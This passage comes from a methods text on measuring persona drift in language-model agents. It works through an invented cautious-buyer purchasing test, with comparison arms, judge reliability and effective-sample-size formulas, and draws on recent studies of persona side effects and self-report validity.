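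One simple measure of caution uses a set of ten purchases. In each, the agent can buy from a well-reviewed seller or pay less to a seller without reviews. Its caution score, from 0 to 10, is the number of times it picks the well-reviewed seller.

A questionnaire would be easier to run, but it may not predict what the agent buys. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) studied when the self-reports of 11 models predict their behaviour on four tasks. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, yielding to other people's answers, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. One questionnaire covered the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, and the other asked about the task itself, for example whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully.

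When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, excluding implicit bias, which is within the usual range for people. The Big Five answers predicted almost nothing (0.07 at best). When the task came in a separate conversation, the correlation for yielding to others fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the one for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The models' self-reports about yielding were fairly similar in both set-ups but their behaviour differed, so the questionnaire had apparently influenced how they behaved in the task.

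Persona prompts made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, but did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked it. A tester should therefore score the buyer's purchases directly and give any questionnaire to a separate copy of the agent.

The persona description also needs to specify the domain each trait applies to. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of risk preference and found that different measures agreed poorly. Someone who is careful with money may still drive fast, so an agent that buys cautiously but chooses a risky route to work has not necessarily drifted from its persona.

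Behavioural tasks were also much less reliable than self-reports in people. Reliability is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, and it averaged 0.25 for tasks such as lotteries and 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks. If r is the reliability of one task, the reliability of k equivalent tasks together is:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.25, matching the self-reports takes five tasks, which is a reason to use many purchases. However, repeating one type of purchase makes the score more precise without making it a broader measure of caution.

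#### Choices that should stay the same

A persona prompt can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the persona. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, told models that a user liked or disliked risk, then asked which of two otherwise identical phone cases the user would choose, a bright orange one or a muted grey one. Changing only the attitude to risk changed the choice of colour. For two options, the size of this side effect is:

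S = |P(orange | likes risk) − P(orange | dislikes risk)|

If the model picks orange 80 per cent of the time for the risk-lover and 30 per cent for the other user, S is 0.5. Ren and colleagues counted any S above 0.15 as a side effect. They tested five open models in 477 invented situations involving colour or sound preferences. Side effects appeared in at most 3.6 per cent of the situations when the prompt stated a definite preference, such as for muted colours. They appeared in 37.7 to 76.3 per cent, depending on the model, when the prompt stated that the user had no preference.

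The models could usually report correctly that the user had no preference, so testing whether they understood the prompt would not have revealed the problem. In the open models, the side effect arose mainly when the model read the risk description while comparing the options. Blocking this route reduced the side effect by 72 to 88 per cent, but also removed most of the persona's intended effect.

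Such side effects can distort the main result. In an investment task, Ren and colleagues randomly assigned a vivid brochure colour to one of two funds and a muted colour to the other. The persona's effect on choosing the riskier fund was 95.0 percentage points when that fund had the vivid colour and 69.5 when it had the muted one. Three of the five models accounted for this gap. The shopping test should therefore not give unreviewed sellers the brightest photographs. Alternating the colours only partly fixes this, because the average over both arrangements still understated the persona's effect in four models.

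The test should include a few choices unrelated to the persona, such as the colour of a phone case, at every measurement point. In ten-turn dialogues, an instruction to limit the persona's scope kept side effects on such choices small and the intended effect strong at every measured turn in only three of eight models.

### The reference point

To detect drift, the researcher compares the agent's later behaviour with its behaviour at the start. Comparing it with the persona description or with real people would also count any level error, meaning a mismatch that was already there at the start.

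Researchers should measure the agent before the interaction starts, as in the test by Luo and Laban. They should take several measurements at that point, because a single one contains chance variation. If every agent has a true caution score of 8 but some score 9 at first by luck, those agents will tend to score lower next time even if nothing has changed. Such changes cancel out over all runs, but they mislead a researcher who studies only the agents that scored as most cautious at the start.

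Leins and colleagues checked whether chance differences at the start explained their results by subtracting each ADHD conversation's first score from every later one and repeating their main analysis. All five types of reminder still slowed the decline.

### Where to measure

Measurements taken only at the beginning and end of a conversation can't distinguish a sudden early change from a steady decline. Leins and colleagues fitted five possible curves to the conversations without reminders, and a line with a bend after the second checkpoint fitted clearly better than a straight one. They chose this shape before comparing the reminders, which reduced the temptation to pick the curve that made a reminder look best.

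Measuring a long-running agent at steps 0, 1, 5, 25, 100 and 400 would be more informative than measuring it at six evenly spaced steps, because the shift in the coding sessions usually came early. The researcher should also measure immediately before and after the harness compacts the context or resumes a session, and log what the harness sends to the model.

A researcher who probes a copy of the session can use the same ten purchases every time. If the questions have to stay in the conversation, the test needs two equally difficult sets, with half of the agents getting each set first. Otherwise a harder second set could look like drift. The researcher also has to account for runs that end early.

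### The comparison arms

An *arm* is a group of runs under one set of conditions. In this invented test, agents make the ten purchases before and after a day's work. Some agents have the cautious persona and others have none. The history between the two rounds of purchases is either the real record of the day or meaningless filler of the same length.

| Persona | History | First score | Second score | Change |
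|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious buyer | Real | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| Cautious buyer | Filler | 8.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| None | Real | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The cautious buyer loses 3.0 points over the real day and 1.0 point over the filler, so length accounts for 1.0 point of the real day's loss and content for the other 2.0. This assumes that the filler affects the agent only through its length. To check this assumption, the researcher could add an arm with an unrelated real session.

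The agents without a persona show how much the instruction still matters. At first, the persona raises the score from 3.0 to 8.0, an effect of 5.0 points. After the real day it raises the score only from 3.5 to 5.0, an effect of 1.5. The persona has therefore lost 70 per cent of its effect:

loss = (5.0 − 1.5) / 5.0 = 0.70

The cautious buyer's own score fell by only 37.5 per cent, from 8.0 to 5.0. The two percentages differ because a model without any persona scores 3.0, so that part of the score never came from the instruction. The same numbers also fit both agents having moved 70 per cent of the way towards a score of about 3.7. On that reading, the day's record has largely replaced the prompt in determining how this buyer behaves.

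A fourth arm gives filler to an agent without a persona. If that agent's score stays at 3.0, the persona's effect after filler is 4.0 points. The effect shrank by 3.5 points over the real day, of which 1.0 is due to length and 2.5 to content. Content accounts for a larger share of this loss than of the fall in the cautious buyer's own score, because the real day also raised the score of the agent without a persona.

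That rise of 0.5 depends on whose history the agents read. If every arm uses the record of a cautious buyer's day, the agent without a persona sees careful purchases labelled as its own and may imitate them. If each agent works through its own day, the agents will differ in both history and prompt. A thorough study would include both designs, because a shared record isolates the effect of the instruction and separate records show what would happen in use.

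#### Separating the model from the persona

If Claude plays the cautious buyer and GPT plays the reckless one, any difference in their behaviour could come from the model rather than the persona. A test can separate the two effects by having each model play every persona.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, did this in 214 simulations of a social network. They took the personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and assigned them to five open models in rotation. They then calculated how much of the variation in comments per post the model and the persona could each explain:

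| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The same persona received 23 per cent fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small than when it ran on gpt-oss-20b. The gap appeared in the first quarter of the simulations and shrank slightly afterwards, so it did not develop through drift. A researcher who had run each persona on only one model could have mistaken the effect of the model for an effect of the persona.

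These percentages depend on the experiment's design, so they are not general estimates of how much personas matter. The number of agents rose along with the number of models, and more extreme personas would probably have explained more. Comments also measure how others respond, not whether an agent stays in character. A classifier could recognise personas from the agents' own writing, though less reliably than models. It identified the persona in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent by chance, and the model in 92 per cent.

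### Adding rewards, risks and disagreement

The day's work may also change how the buyer reacts to its circumstances. To find out, the researcher gives separate copies of the agent the same purchases in four situations. One is neutral, one adds a bonus for buying today, one raises the chance that the unreviewed seller will cheat, and one has three other agents urging the buyer to take the cheap offer. The scores below are again invented:

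| Situation | Before the day | Reaction | After the day | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8.0 | – | 5.0 | – |
| Bonus for buying today | 7.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Greater risk of fraud | 9.0 | +1.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Group urges the purchase | 7.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

Each reaction is the difference from the neutral score at the same time. Drift in the reaction is the difference between the two reactions:

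ΔR = (late score with the change − late neutral score) − (early score with the change − early neutral score)

The bonus lowers caution by 1.0 point both times, so the agent's reaction to it is fixed. If the researcher had introduced the bonus halfway through the day and compared only the first and last scores, they would have mistaken the whole fall from 8.0 to 4.0 for drift, when 3.0 points are drift and 1.0 is the reaction to the bonus.

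The other two reactions have changed. The agent no longer becomes more careful when fraud is more likely, and it gives way to the group four times as strongly as before. The filler arm tests whether a long context alone can cause these changes. If the reaction to the group were also −2.0 after filler, the day's content would not be needed to explain it.

The full test combines two persona settings (with and without), three histories (none, filler and real) and four situations, which makes 24 conditions. It needs fewer than 24 sets of conversations, because copies of one session can face all four situations. The group should follow a script, because live agents would adapt to the buyer and the pressure would differ between runs. The group should also be right in some trials.

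The limits of the scale can make it look as if an agent's reaction to risk has changed. An agent that already has the maximum caution score of 10 can't score higher when the risk rises. Including some easier and some harder decisions leaves room for scores to rise or fall.

### Who scores

A program can count the buyer's safe purchases, but a persona that shows mainly in conversation needs a judge. Leins and colleagues used four judge models, which did not see the persona instructions. A single judge's scores had a reliability of 0.90, and the average of the four judges' scores had a reliability of 0.97.

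High agreement does not guarantee correct scores, because judges can share a mistake. The four judge models in that experiment also played the student, so they might have had the same mistaken idea of how a student with ADHD talks. A sample of human ratings can reveal such errors if it includes both early and late segments. A judge that is stricter with late segments would make an unchanged agent appear to drift. Showing the judge the segments in random order at least prevents it from using their position.

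Asking the same judge to rate the same answer again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, repeated judgements were so strongly correlated that ten were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would have been worth no more than two. Persona ratings may be less strongly correlated, but paying for a different judge or a human rater is likely to add more information than paying for another rating from the same model.

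### How many independent observations there are

Repeated measurements of one conversation are not independent either. A buyer that is unusually careful at the first checkpoint will probably be careful at the second, because both scores come from the same run with the same accumulated history. If n conversations have m checkpoints each, and ρ is the correlation between scores from the same conversation, the equivalent number of independent scores is:

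N = n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses this formula for repeated trials of programming tasks. With 100 conversations, 7 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.6, the denominator is 1 + 6 · 0.6 = 4.6. The 700 scores therefore give about as much information about the average as 152 independent ones. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average is 0.16. Treating the 700 scores as independent would understate it as 0.08.

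Correlation between answers to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was only 0.258, but the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

The same correlation makes drift easier to measure. Differences between conversations that last from the first reading to the second cancel out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, the standard deviation of the change is:

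σ_change = σ · √(2 · (1 − ρ))

With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.6, the standard deviation of the change is 1.8. Over 100 conversations, the average change has a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.28 if the early and late scores came from two separate sets of 100 conversations. Dividing the sample by 4.6 would therefore be the wrong correction for a comparison within conversations. A test of 100 conversations has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of about 0.5 points. For the same chance of detecting a difference in decline between two arms of 100 conversations each, the difference must be about 0.7 points.

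Leins and colleagues used a *mixed model*, which handles both the average and the change. A simple version is:

score = (a + a_i) + (b + b_i) · t + error

Here, a is the average starting score and b is the average change per checkpoint. The terms a_i and b_i let conversation i start at its own level and change at its own rate. Without b_i, a few conversations that decline sharply could make the average decline look more certain than it is.

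#### Agents that talk to each other

Separate agents may not count as separate observations if they interact. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, created groups of eight copies of one model that differed only in a private briefing. Some groups discussed a budget for 30 rounds and others did not. Before and after, all the agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget.

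The researchers added up the absolute changes in the five personality traits. This total was 0.917 points higher in the groups that had discussed one budget, and 0.912 points higher for a second budget, or about 0.18 points per trait. When each agent instead wrote a similar amount of text alone, the increase was roughly three quarters as large, and the difference between talking and writing alone could have been due to chance. Much of the change may therefore come from accumulating text, whether or not anyone replies.

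Every agent in a group can also change independently of the others. The direct measure of dependence is how similarly agents in the same group changed, and those correlations ranged only from −0.079 to 0.129. At the highest correlation, eight agents provided about as much information as four independent ones, and at the lowest there was no sign that agents had become more alike. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating each group as one observation. This is the safe choice because a researcher can't know the correlation in advance. Ten discussions among eight buyers each would then count as ten observations rather than 80.

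### How much a realistic person should change

The invented test has no arm that shows what a cautious person would do after the same day. Suppose that real buyers who also start at 8.0 read the same record and then score 6.5, because most of the unreviewed sellers turned out to be honest. Half of the agent's 3.0-point fall would then be a reasonable response to experience, and the other 1.5 points would be excess. The researcher should not also subtract the 1.0 point due to length, because length is only one cause of the agent's fall and the human comparison shows how large the whole fall should have been.

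People also fluctuate without any lasting change. In the human data behind the benchmark by Vaid and Whillans, about three quarters of the variation in states such as work engagement is between people, and one quarter is within each person from day to day. If agents' caution scores had the same split and an overall standard deviation of 2, each agent's scores would have a standard deviation of 1. One agent moving from 8 to 7 would then be unremarkable, but an average fall of one point across 100 agents would need an explanation, because random fluctuations would largely cancel out.

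The cause of a change matters as well as its size. In most models, the simulated employees' states varied from day to day by a plausible amount, but had little to do with what had happened to them. The correlation between the day's events and the employee's state was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in people. Repeated ratings of the same day were almost identical, so randomness in the ratings does not explain the weak correlation.

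Larger events can change a personality more permanently. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 personas a personality questionnaire before and after each of 11 life events, such as a promotion, divorce or chronic illness. Earlier research on people provided an expected direction of change for 27 combinations of event and trait. Across 11 models, the personas changed in the expected direction for 14 combinations and in the opposite direction for 13. For example, people tend to become less conscientious after retirement, but in every model most of the personas that changed became more conscientious.

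To measure ordinary variation, Wang and colleagues also had eight models repeat the questionnaire without an event. Trait scores moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.100 to 0.237 after an event. The events clearly changed the answers, but those changes were almost unrelated to changes in the personas' decisions in ten everyday scenarios (correlations of 0.003 to 0.105).

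The evidence that the changes were the wrong size is weaker. Only 11.0 to 16.4 per cent of them fell within what the researchers took as the human range, 0.035 to 0.14 points. That range comes from average changes in groups of people, but individuals vary much more, with a spread that Wang and colleagues put at 0.5 to 0.8 points. If individual changes vary that much, only about 5 to 8 per cent of real people would fall within the range. The questionnaire is also too coarse, because trait scores move in steps of 0.1 to 0.125 points and only a change of one step can fall within the range. The human changes also developed over months or years, while the personas answered immediately after reflecting on the event.

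A sound human comparison would follow the same people through the events the agents face, including the changed reward, the changed risk and the disagreeing group. It would report the spread of individual changes as well as the average. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) distinguishes matching people's answers from matching how an intervention changes those answers.
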